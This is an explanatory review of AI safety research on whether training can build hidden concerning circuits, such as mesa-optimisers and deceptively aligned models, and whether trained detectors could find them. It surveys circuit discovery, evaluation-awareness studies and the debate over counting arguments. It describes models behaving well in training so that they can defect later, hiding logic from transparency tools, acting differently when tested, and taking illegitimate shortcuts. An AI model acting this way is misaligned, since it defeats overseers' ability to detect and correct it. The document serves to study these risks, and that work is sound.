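# Dangerous circuits that form during training, and whether a model could learn to detect them

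## The scenario and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them until the network does well on a set of examples. Because nobody writes the resulting computation by hand, nobody knows in advance everything it will contain, and some AI safety researchers have argued that it could come to contain a dangerous part that no designer asked for. For example, a part might check whether the current input looks like a test and, if so, suppress some unwanted behaviour. The best-known versions of this worry involve mesa-optimisers and deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that itself searches among options according to its own objective. Deceptive alignment is good behaviour in training that serves a different goal the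 model has. One proposed remedy is a detector, a second model trained to judge from another model's weights, activations or reports whether something of this kind is present.

Both the danger and the remedy are hypotheses. Stating them precisely requires some terms, mostly from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks run.

### How training sets the weights

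A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They normally stay fixed while the finished network is in use, and together with its layout they determine what it computes. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they differ from one input to the next. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect its weights without running it, but its activations exist only for inputs that someone has fed in. A part of the network that is inactive on those inputs may leave little trace in the activations.

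Training usually works by gradient descent. Take a language model, whose task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and a formula called the loss scores how badly it did. Typically the loss is $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7; one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training program then calculates, for each weight $w$, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved slightly. Those rates of change make up the gradient, and every weight takes a small step against its own:

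$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that developers set. If raising a weight increases the loss at a rate of 2, and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. The program updates all the weights at once in this way, then repeats the process with other batches of text many thousands of times.

This rule doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its answers. Developers choose the data, the loss and the layout, and they get whatever weights the training steps reach. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe large models as beginning unorganised and acquiring internal structure during training. Some of that structure can appear quite suddenly. They argue that most of the later training meant to make a model helpful or safe also shapes the model's internal structure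 only indirectly, by changing the data it learns from.

### From network to circuit

A computational graph represents a network as components and the connections along which they pass numbers. In a language model, the components might be attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which transform the information at a single position. Researchers can treat each neuron as a separate component or group a whole block of neurons into one.

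A subgraph is any selection of components and connections from the computational graph. Nearly all subgraphs have no identifiable function. A circuit is a subgraph that experiments have shown to carry out an identifiable computation. A concerning circuit is one whose computation produces or conceals behaviour that developers would not accept.

In the experiments, a researcher overwrites the activations at some component or connection, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and measures how much the output changes. In ablation, the researcher replaces the activations with zeros or with an average over many inputs, so they carry no information about the current input. In patching, the replacement is the value that the same component had on a different input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer patching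 because other interpretability projects had used it. They also cite an argument by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages push a network too far from the states that real inputs produce. A drop in performance might then reflect that disruption more than the loss of anything the network needed.

The running example comes from GPT-2 Small, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019 that is tiny by current standards. Given the words "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a two-digit number greater than 17. To find out which parts of the model do this, researchers measure the total probability it gives to acceptable endings minus the total it gives to the others. They also write a second set of sentences in which the starting year ends in 01, which rules out almost no endings. They run the model on one of these sentences and record its activations. Then they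 run it on the 1517 sentence, but replace what passes along one connection with the recorded value. If the difference in probability falls sharply, the connection matters to the task and researchers next examine what feeds into it, whereas little change means the connection was carrying little that the task needs.

Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already traced this circuit by hand, which is slow work. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm they named ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, likens the procedure to clearing a web of tangled cables by taking out the ones a task can do without. ACDC starts at the network's output and works back towards the input. At each component it tries removing every incoming connection in turn, where "removing" means patching in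 the value from the other sentence. With $G$ for the full network, $H$ for what remains of it so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ for the same thing minus one more connection, the removal becomes permanent if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the reduced network's predictions differ from the original's, and is zero when they agree exactly. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$. A higher threshold gives a smaller but less faithful circuit.

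On the dates task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, and earlier manual work had already found all 68. The model has only 144 attention heads, but it has that many connections because each component can read the output of every earlier one and each head has three separate inputs. This result is decent evidence that at least some behaviours depend on a small part of a network that researchers can find.

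Nobody can find circuits in a network with 32,000 connections by going through all the candidates. Each connection is either in a subgraph or out of it, so there are $2^{32{,}000}$ possible subgraphs, a number with more than 9,600 digits. ACDC instead tests connections one at a time, which takes about as many tests as there are connections. But its result depends on choices made along the way, and in one experiment the order in which it visited the connections changed the result. On two toy networks whose algorithm the researchers knew in advance, ACDC did poorly with patched activations and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros, one of the replacements that Chan and colleagues had argued against. ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the behaviour under study. This matters especially here because a circuit that conceals something might consist partly of components that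 suppress a behaviour.

A more basic obstacle is that ACDC needs a known behaviour to start from, with a set of prompts that bring it out and a measure of how strongly it appears. These are easy to write for the dates task, but they don't exist for a concerning circuit whose effects developers have never seen. Circuit discovery can explain a dangerous behaviour that someone has already observed, but it is much less obvious how it could find one that nobody has. Much of the appeal of a trained detector is that it might recognise the circuit without anyone having to trigger it first.

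### Why testing behaviour may not settle the matter

A model's internal computation matters even if the model behaves well in every test, partly because different computations can produce the same good results. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress that many different settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well, and that some of them solve the problem in qualitatively different ways, which can lead to different behavior on inputs unlike those in training. They conclude that standard testing cannot give assurance of safety for widely deployed, generally capable systems. The argument shows that equal scores cannot rule out a dangerous alternative, but it doesn't show that any of the alternatives is dangerous or that training tends to land on a dangerous one.

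The other part concerns models that can tell a test from ordinary use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading models before their release. In one examination, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The examination was part of the work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) covered it in the Chinese press. In AISI's accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many properties that allow overseers to catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

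A model that considers whether it is in a test may still act as it would anywhere else, so the 96% is not a rate of deception, or even of changed behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), working at OpenAI, looked for changed behaviour directly in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for moved the results substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

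*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some evidence pointing the other way, from a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and covered a single environment and a single added line, the most telling of the changes from an earlier post. The result may also conflict less with OpenAI's than it seems to, because the line told the model roughly what the test was measuring as well as that it was being tested.

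A model can also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used interpretability tools to look for such awareness in the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, and criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect on those choices. The criticism seems fair, because without the direction a reader cannot tell whether the model's good results overstate or understate how well it will behave in use.

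So behavioural tests remain informative, but their results for recent models need correcting by an unknown amount. For a circuit that responds to signs of testing, that correction could account for the entire result.

### Five claims

The scenario, from the formation of a dangerous part to its reliable detection, is a sequence of five claims. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, and the kinds of evidence for them differ greatly, so it is best to consider them one at a time and in order.

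1. Training can build a concerning circuit. Gradient descent permits this, but permission is cheap. The circuit, or something it grew out of, would also have to lower the loss or come along with something that does, and perhaps in practice it rarely would.
2. The circuit is separable enough from the rest of the network for someone to find it. The dates circuit was, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect learned programs often to resemble "ensembles of partial programs and heuristics". Dangerous behaviour might come out of hundreds of components that spend most of their time on harmless work.
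3. It leaves a mark in the weights or activations, one that distinguishes it from harmless circuits. A circuit that recognises tests could serve deception, or it could just help a model answer exam questions, and the two might look alike from inside.
4. A detector can learn that mark from the examples available. Researchers can plant flaws in models on purpose and train a detector on those. Whether planted flaws resemble ones that training would produce by itself is a separate matter.
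5. The detector still works on real cases, and goes on working after developers act on its verdicts. If they retrain every model that it flags until the alarm stops, they may remove the circuit, or they may only remove the mark.

The order is not strictly logical, because the third claim could be true even if the second is false. Behaviour spread across a whole network, with no separable circuit behind it, might still shift the activations in a way that a detector could learn. If the first claim is false, there is nothing to detect, but developers would have a hard time knowing that without a detector they had reason to trust.

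## Early arguments about hidden optimisers and a trained checker

The first of the five claims, that training can build a concerning circuit, began as pure theory. In 2018 and 2019 a few researchers, writing mostly on the AI Alignment Forum, tried to work out whether a learning procedure could produce something with its own goal. Their discussions also led to an early proposal for a trained checker.

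### Can the smallest circuit contain a daemon?

In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered an ordinary procedure in which we search for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, then use it to predict the future. The search might return what he calls a daemon, a process that pursues some goal and predicts well only because that currently serves the goal. For example, it might have worked out that the search keeps only good predictors. Under different conditions, good predictions might stop serving the goal, and the daemon would then output whatever served the goal instead.

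Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and favours short ones. He attributed this to "too much compute", since a short program can still run for a very long time. He suspected that the problem would go away if the search selected only for efficiency, and asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. "Circuit" here means a fixed arrangement of logic gates such as AND and NOT, not a part of a trained network.

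His intuition was that it can't. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 gates, of which 900 compute the prediction and 100 compute whether predicting well is worthwhile. On every problem in the search, those 100 gates output "yes", so they could be replaced with a fixed "yes" that can never become "no". The resulting circuit would have about 900 gates and do the job equally well, so the original wasn't the smallest.

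Turning this into a proof is hard. Christiano thought the most serious difficulty was defining a daemon, since nobody had a precise account of "optimisation". The split into 900 gates and 100 is also an assumption. The two computations could be tangled together, in the extreme case by cryptographic obfuscation, and then no efficient procedure could take the daemon and return the smaller circuit. A proof would therefore have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it. In the worst case, such obfuscation could also defeat a detector, although there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce it.

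The comments included a case that deletion doesn't cover. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but it gave them a liking for tasty food and friends, which used to promote that success. Deriving every action from "maximise fitness" would take far more computation, so an efficient circuit might contain goals like these and keep pursuing them where they no longer help. Christiano agreed, and distinguished upstream daemons, which pursue something that normally causes the wanted result, from downstream daemons, which pursue something that the wanted result brings about, such as their own survival. Deletion works only against downstream daemons. He had usually thought upstream daemons much more likely but easier to handle, because tests across a broad range of situations should expose them, whereas a downstream daemon would wait for the first chance to defect unnoticed.

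Another commenter proposed a counterexample in which a circuit is trained to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The circuit has to model the opponent, so even the smallest one contains an adversary. To meet the objection that the task itself asked for an adversary, the commenter added a second version. In this version, the opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games, and during training it plays as a different agent that picks strategies whose best response is as exploitable as possible. The smallest circuit learns to predict this agent and wins in training, but its predictions make it lose the later games. Removing the goal-seeking would remove part of what the circuit has to predict. A reply in the thread suggested excluding problems that have goal-seeking built into them, which seems reasonable for a theorem but less so for language models, whose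 training data consists largely of the output of goal-seeking people.

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the question at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, argued more generally in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive. For some sets of tasks, such as classifying images from many different collections of examples, the most efficient solution may be to run a learning algorithm on each task. Only the algorithm has to be fast, not the models it finds. If it finds a deceptive model for even one task, then the smallest circuit for a single task that combines them all behaves deceptively.

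The result depends heavily on its conditions. One commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work for any other predicate. Another asked why an efficient program would learn a policy when it could have the policy hard-coded. Hubinger answered that with enough tasks, storing the solutions takes more resources than learning them. A later commenter on *Open question* found his argument reasonably convincing, but left open whether a penalty on computation might still work if the inner search applied the same penalty.

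### Mesa-optimisers and deceptive alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They dropped the term "daemon" as potentially misleading and defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Because this definition depends on what a system computes, behaviour alone can't show whether the system is an optimiser. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do this, so the cap isn't an optimiser.

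Gradient descent is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that give a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser, and the loss or reward is its base objective. A mesa-optimiser scores its own options by a mesa-objective. Developers choose the base objective, but nobody writes the mesa-objective, which only has to produce good results in training. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent would earn the same reward whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red, until it met a blue door.

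*Risks from Learned Optimization* also warns that a mesa-optimiser is the whole network running an optimisation algorithm, and shouldn't be pictured as a subagent that emerges inside it. So even if the paper's argument is entirely right, there may not be a separable concerning circuit to find.

Why would training favour a network that searches? Their main argument is about variety. Suppose an environment contains $N$ situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can tune the network's responses directly, which spreads the effort over all $N$ situations. Or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search procedure that supplies $x$ bits in whatever situation comes up. The best amount of search is

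$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Hubinger and colleagues leave the function $f$ unspecified. If $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 10{,}000$, the best network for 10 situations gets 5 bits per situation from search and 997.5 from tuning. With 100 situations, it gets 50 from search and 75 from tuning. With 1,000, the whole budget goes into search, and each situation gets 100 bits, compared with 10 from tuning alone. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. A second argument is that search is compact. A general maze-solver can be shorter to write down than the list of turns through one very long maze, and training tends to favour simpler solutions.

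But some features of training may make hidden optimisers less likely to form. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to help, and a search algorithm may be useless until a large part of it is in place. Search also takes time to run, so pressure for speed favours ready-made rules of thumb.

In deceptive alignment, good behaviour in training protects the mesa-objective from change. Hubinger and colleagues give three necessary conditions:

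1. The mesa-objective extends across parameter updates, so that what happens after the next change to the weights matters to it.
2. The mesa-optimiser can model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular base objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

They illustrate this with a robot on a 3×3 grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B. There are five episodes, and training can modify the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, it gets there only once, because training then changes its objective to A. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, training doesn't change its objective, and it can reach B in the remaining three. A robot that doesn't have the intended goal therefore does best by behaving well in training.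 If the robot couldn't tell which episode it was in, it would do best to choose at random, going to B somewhat more than half the time.

If a network reached this state, training might do little to correct it. Its outputs would already be what the base objective rewards, so the loss would put almost no pressure on the mesa-objective to change. Hubinger and colleagues describe the mesa-objective as "crystallizing". An outside observer would see the problem only when the model defected.

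"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) distinguishes whether the conditions for deceptive alignment are possible from whether they are likely. It leaves open when training would encourage objectives that extend across updates, and suggests that checking for chances to defect would use computation that an honest model could use for the task. It describes its own analysis as speculative and states that existing systems at the time certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. The paper makes a decent case that deceptive alignment is coherent, but gives much less reason to expect it.

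### From "could" to "will"

A counting argument usually connects the two. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on whether AIs will scheme, gives a strict version and a hazy one. In the strict version, a model that earns high reward honestly needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it a reason to seek high reward in training. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, training should select a schemer. The hazy version is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. A related simplicity argument is that training favours simplicity, and a schemer's goal can be very simple.

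Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would also prove that neural networks never generalise. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs, and an astronomical number of functions fit the examples but give arbitrary answers elsewhere. The share of these functions that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. If the counting argument were sound, the network should fail on new sums, but in practice such networks do generalise.

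Ordinary training finds networks that generalise well, even though networks that fit the training data and generalise badly also exist. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who found such bad networks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded failure on held-out data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set and close to chance on new examples, and they often lay close in weight space to the good ones. Gradient descent evidently doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

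*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the underlying problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The probability is one in three if the chord joins two random points on the circle, one in two if its midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and one in four if its midpoint is chosen at random inside the circle. There is no correct answer unless we know how the chord was drawn, and the same problem applies to claims about "most possible goals". The post still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how training really works.

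Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay thought it counted the wrong things. If we count settings of the weights, or programs, instead of the functions they compute, simple functions make up a large share of the count, because many different settings produce each of them. This count predicts that networks generalise. It may still favour schemers, since they could have many different simple goals.

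The disagreement is then about what good generalisation shows. One commenter cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained on a video game learned to run to the right, where the coin always was, instead of going for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this, which suggests that modest variety in the data can be enough for a model to learn the intended goal. But it worked because an agent with the wrong goal visibly missed coins. A schemer that understood its situation would collect the coin wherever it was, so more varied training wouldn't expose it. The addition network is limited as evidence in the same way, because one would expect good results on held-out examples from both an honest model and a deceptively aligned one.

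Belrose and Pope give further arguments, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". They argue that networks behave like ensembles of shallow networks, which would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks are also biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue. They also doubt that an inner objective would control much. For example, a hospital planner might use a language model to generate many operation plans, then pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to bring a lawsuit. More search wouldn't make this system blackmail anyone, but it would find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating.

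Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and replied that direct evidence about which models training favours would quickly outweigh any counting argument. That seems right. Counting is a reason not to dismiss scheming before investigating it, but it isn't a way to estimate how likely scheming is. The figure of 0.1% is also hard to justify, because it relies on general tendencies of networks, and researchers have closely examined exceptions to at least one of them.

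### Planning that nobody programmed

If networks are bundles of shallow rules of thumb, a chess network that picks its move in a single pass shouldn't be looking ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. They removed the search and studied only the network, which is about the size of GPT-2 Small and still plays very strongly.

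From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't, because these were the most likely to need look-ahead. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could patch one square at a time with values from a slightly altered position. The square the player would move to on their following turn, two half-moves ahead, was unusually important. Patching it in one of the later layers could cut the probability of the correct move from, for example, 50% to 13%. They also found an attention head that often carries information from this future square back to the square of the immediate move. That connection is one number among about 1.5 million attention values, and setting it to zero had nearly as large an effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A small classifier trained on the activations could predict the best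 move two half-moves ahead with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela's look-ahead depends heavily on the position, but can extend to seven moves and include alternative lines of play.

The evidence is more detailed for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. The network stores its plans in 59 of its 96 channels, which are grids of activations that match the board. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they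 erased what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps, the proportion of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points when they did the same to the other 37. To check whether the difference was just due to the number of channels erased, they erased a random 37 of the 59, and the proportion still fell by 41.3 points.

Taufeeque and colleagues could also follow how a plan forms. The network starts short path segments at the boxes and at the targets, and learned weights extend them square by square from both ends. When a path reaches a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers used this understanding to get the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the path-extending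 weights by 1.4.

So training can build something very like search without anyone asking for it, and researchers can find it, at least in small networks. Anthropic's researchers have also found that Claude picks rhyme words before writing the lines that lead up to them. These findings support the first claim and count against treating networks as only shallow heuristics.

Look-ahead of this kind is still far from a hidden goal. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) links planning to the risk of mesa-optimisation, but the plans in these networks serve what training rewarded, which is winning at chess or getting boxes onto targets. A mesa-optimiser, by definition, represents an objective separately and scores options against it, and look-ahead alone doesn't establish that a network does this. Nothing in either game would train a network to represent its own training,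 let alone to predict that training will end. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) also reports that learned priors can override look-ahead in Leela. A network can therefore contain a search process that doesn't determine its behaviour, roughly as Belrose and Pope's hospital example suggests.

The researchers also had advantages that a detector for concerning circuits would lack. They knew what a plan in chess or Sokoban looks like, and the networks happened to store plans in activations that corresponded to squares of the board.

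### A checker trained end to end

In 2019 Matthew Barnett argued on the AI Alignment Forum that looking inside a model might not be enough to catch deception. He pictured a contest between a deceptively aligned model and an overseer of comparable intelligence. The overseer can't read raw weights and depends on a transparency tool, meaning any technique for seeing what goes on inside a model. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of possible models and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of possible descriptions, the arrangement is

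$$T: \mathcal{M} \to \mathcal{D}, \qquad O: \mathcal{D} \to \{\text{True}, \text{False}\}$$

The tool $T$ turns the model into text, charts or pseudocode, and the overseer $O$ uses this to judge whether the model would act deceptively when deployed.

A description is only useful if it is much simpler than the model, so $T$ has to leave things out. Barnett's example is a car-recognition network with a branch that checks whether the scene is dark. If the model has inferred that it will be deployed at night, the branch can be its signal to start misbehaving. But the branch looks like a harmless adjustment for poor lighting, and a tool that prunes minor details could easily drop it. If $m_1$ is an honest model, $m_2$ is a deceptive one, and $T(m_1) = T(m_2)$, then $O$ has to give both the same verdict, however intelligent $O$ is. A model that understood $T$ could put its branch where $T would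 overlook it.

Barnett thought that building a better tool would be self-defeating. A tool that never left out anything important would already have to detect which models were deceptive, so it could output the verdict itself and leave the overseer with nothing to do. He suggested replacing the tool and the overseer with one checker, trained end to end to take in a model and output a verdict.

He compared this to a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator produces fake images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. If someone tried to help the discriminator by showing it only a report on odd shadows and bad lighting, the generator would need to get only the shadows and lighting right. A discriminator that sees the whole image can learn to check shadows by itself, along with anything else that reveals a fake. Barnett admitted one large weakness in the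 proposal, which is that nobody can train a human overseer end to end.

Hubinger disagreed about what the transparency tools were for. He wanted to use them throughout training, so that the model never starts trying to fool them. If someone can hand over an arbitrary model and ask whether it is deceptive, he wrote, "you've already lost". To be deceptive, a model must first care about what happens beyond the current episode, which is the first of the three conditions for deceptive alignment. An overseer that catches this early change can step in while the model still has no reason to hide anything. The tools then only have to work on models that could arise during the training run. Barnett agreed that this would add a lot of safety, but thought that catching deception in a finished model was probably still feasible unless the model was much smarter than its overseer.

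Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for his *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed with Hubinger on this point, provided that deception develops gradually. If it appeared all at once, there would be no early stage to catch. A commenter on Barnett's post asked what data the checker would train on, and why it should generalise from that data to real models.

A GAN's discriminator can get as many labelled images as it needs, because the training program tracks which ones the generator made. A checker would need a large collection of deceptive models with correct labels, and in 2019 nobody could point to a single natural example. A GAN's generator also trains against the discriminator, usually with the aim that the discriminator can no longer tell real images from fake ones. If developers used a checker's verdicts to decide how to train the next model, they could similarly end up with deceptive models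 that the checker can no longer recognise.

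## How circuits form during training

Hubinger's plan to catch deception early depends on how gradually circuits form. The best-documented cases are harmless circuits. Researchers have followed several of them from their first traces to completion, and in some cases the network's internals began changing long before its behaviour did.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the circuit raises the probability of "Dursley". It needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "Dursley" carries a record of "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the later one, the induction head, attends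 to positions with a matching record and raises the probability of the token it finds there. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

The team analysed 34 transformers, the type of network behind current language models, at successive points in their training. They compared each model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, as a rough measure of how much the model learns from the text in front of it. Before a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, its loss on the later token was lower by less than 0.15. By 5 billion tokens the gap was about 0.4, so the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The gap then stayed the same for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models was perhaps 1–2% of the training run. Models with a single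 layer, where one head can't use another's output, showed neither change. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models trained past this window were better at predicting the end of a repeated "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now gave more probability to another "Dursley".

To test whether induction heads cause learning from context, Olsson and colleagues modified the attention heads so that each had direct access to the preceding token. This let induction heads form without a second layer. One-layer models then learned from context, and deeper models began to do so earlier. In small models that contained only attention heads, deleting the induction heads removed almost all of this ability. For large models, the evidence is only correlational. The researchers had few snapshots of these models during training, and something else, such as the network beginning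 to combine its layers, might explain both the formation of induction heads and the improvement in learning from context.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, so someone who knew those three in advance could follow the circuit's formation by tracking three numbers.

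### Grokking on modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

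The finished network treats addition as rotation around a circle. It turns the numbers $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, combines them with trigonometric identities, and gives each candidate answer $c$ a score that is roughly a weighted sum of terms

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five waves peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, whereas removing all the others cut its loss by 70%.

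Understanding the circuit let Nanda and colleagues define two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. The restricted loss is computed with only the five frequencies kept in the output, so it measures how well the new circuit does alone. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with only those five frequencies removed, so it measures how well the network could still do by memorisation.

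For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, its ordinary losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall. The network was starting to rely on the new circuit for sums it had already memorised. Accuracy jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, after the circuit had formed, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which favours the rotation circuit because that circuit works with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

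For about 8,000 passes, someone testing only the network's answers would have missed a circuit forming inside it. This supports the third of the five claims, that a circuit leaves a mark, and in this case the mark came well before the behaviour. But the researchers could see it only because they had already analysed the finished circuit and knew which five frequencies to look for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, researchers typically analyse the completed mechanism first, then apply the measure to earlier snapshots. Like ACDC, this method needs a starting point that an unknown concerning circuit doesn't provide. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

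### Forecasting when a circuit will form

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tries to make such a prediction. The paper models a circuit as $K$ parts, each a function that an attention head performs, and the capability needs all of them. A completeness score $\varphi(t)$ runs from 0 to 1 over training, and the formation time $t^*$ is when it first reaches 0.5. The central assumption is "no partial credit", which means that in the step that determines how long formation takes, all the missing parts have to line up in the same attempt, and having all but one does not help.

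If each part lines up by chance in one attempt out of ten, three parts do so together once in 1,000 attempts and five parts once in 100,000. The rate of formation therefore falls exponentially with the number of parts:

$$J = N \times \nu \times \sigma(c) \times e^{-\beta K} - D$$

Here $N$ is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, $\nu$ is how often an attempt to form it occurs during training, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each extra part. The factor $\sigma(c)$ depends on $c$, the share of the training data that rewards the capability, and $D$ is the rate at which training destroys what has already formed.

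Dong first tested the assumption on a task where it holds by construction. The network must compute whether the number of ones among $K$ particular bits is odd or even, and knowing all but one of the bits is no better than guessing. Dong trained some of the circuit's parts into the networks beforehand and timed how long the rest took to form. Networks that lacked three parts took a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps when the whole circuit had three, four and five parts, respectively. Training time therefore seemed to depend on how many parts were missing, not on the size of the circuit. These medians are very uncertain, though (their 95% intervals all include the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps), so size could still have a moderate effect.

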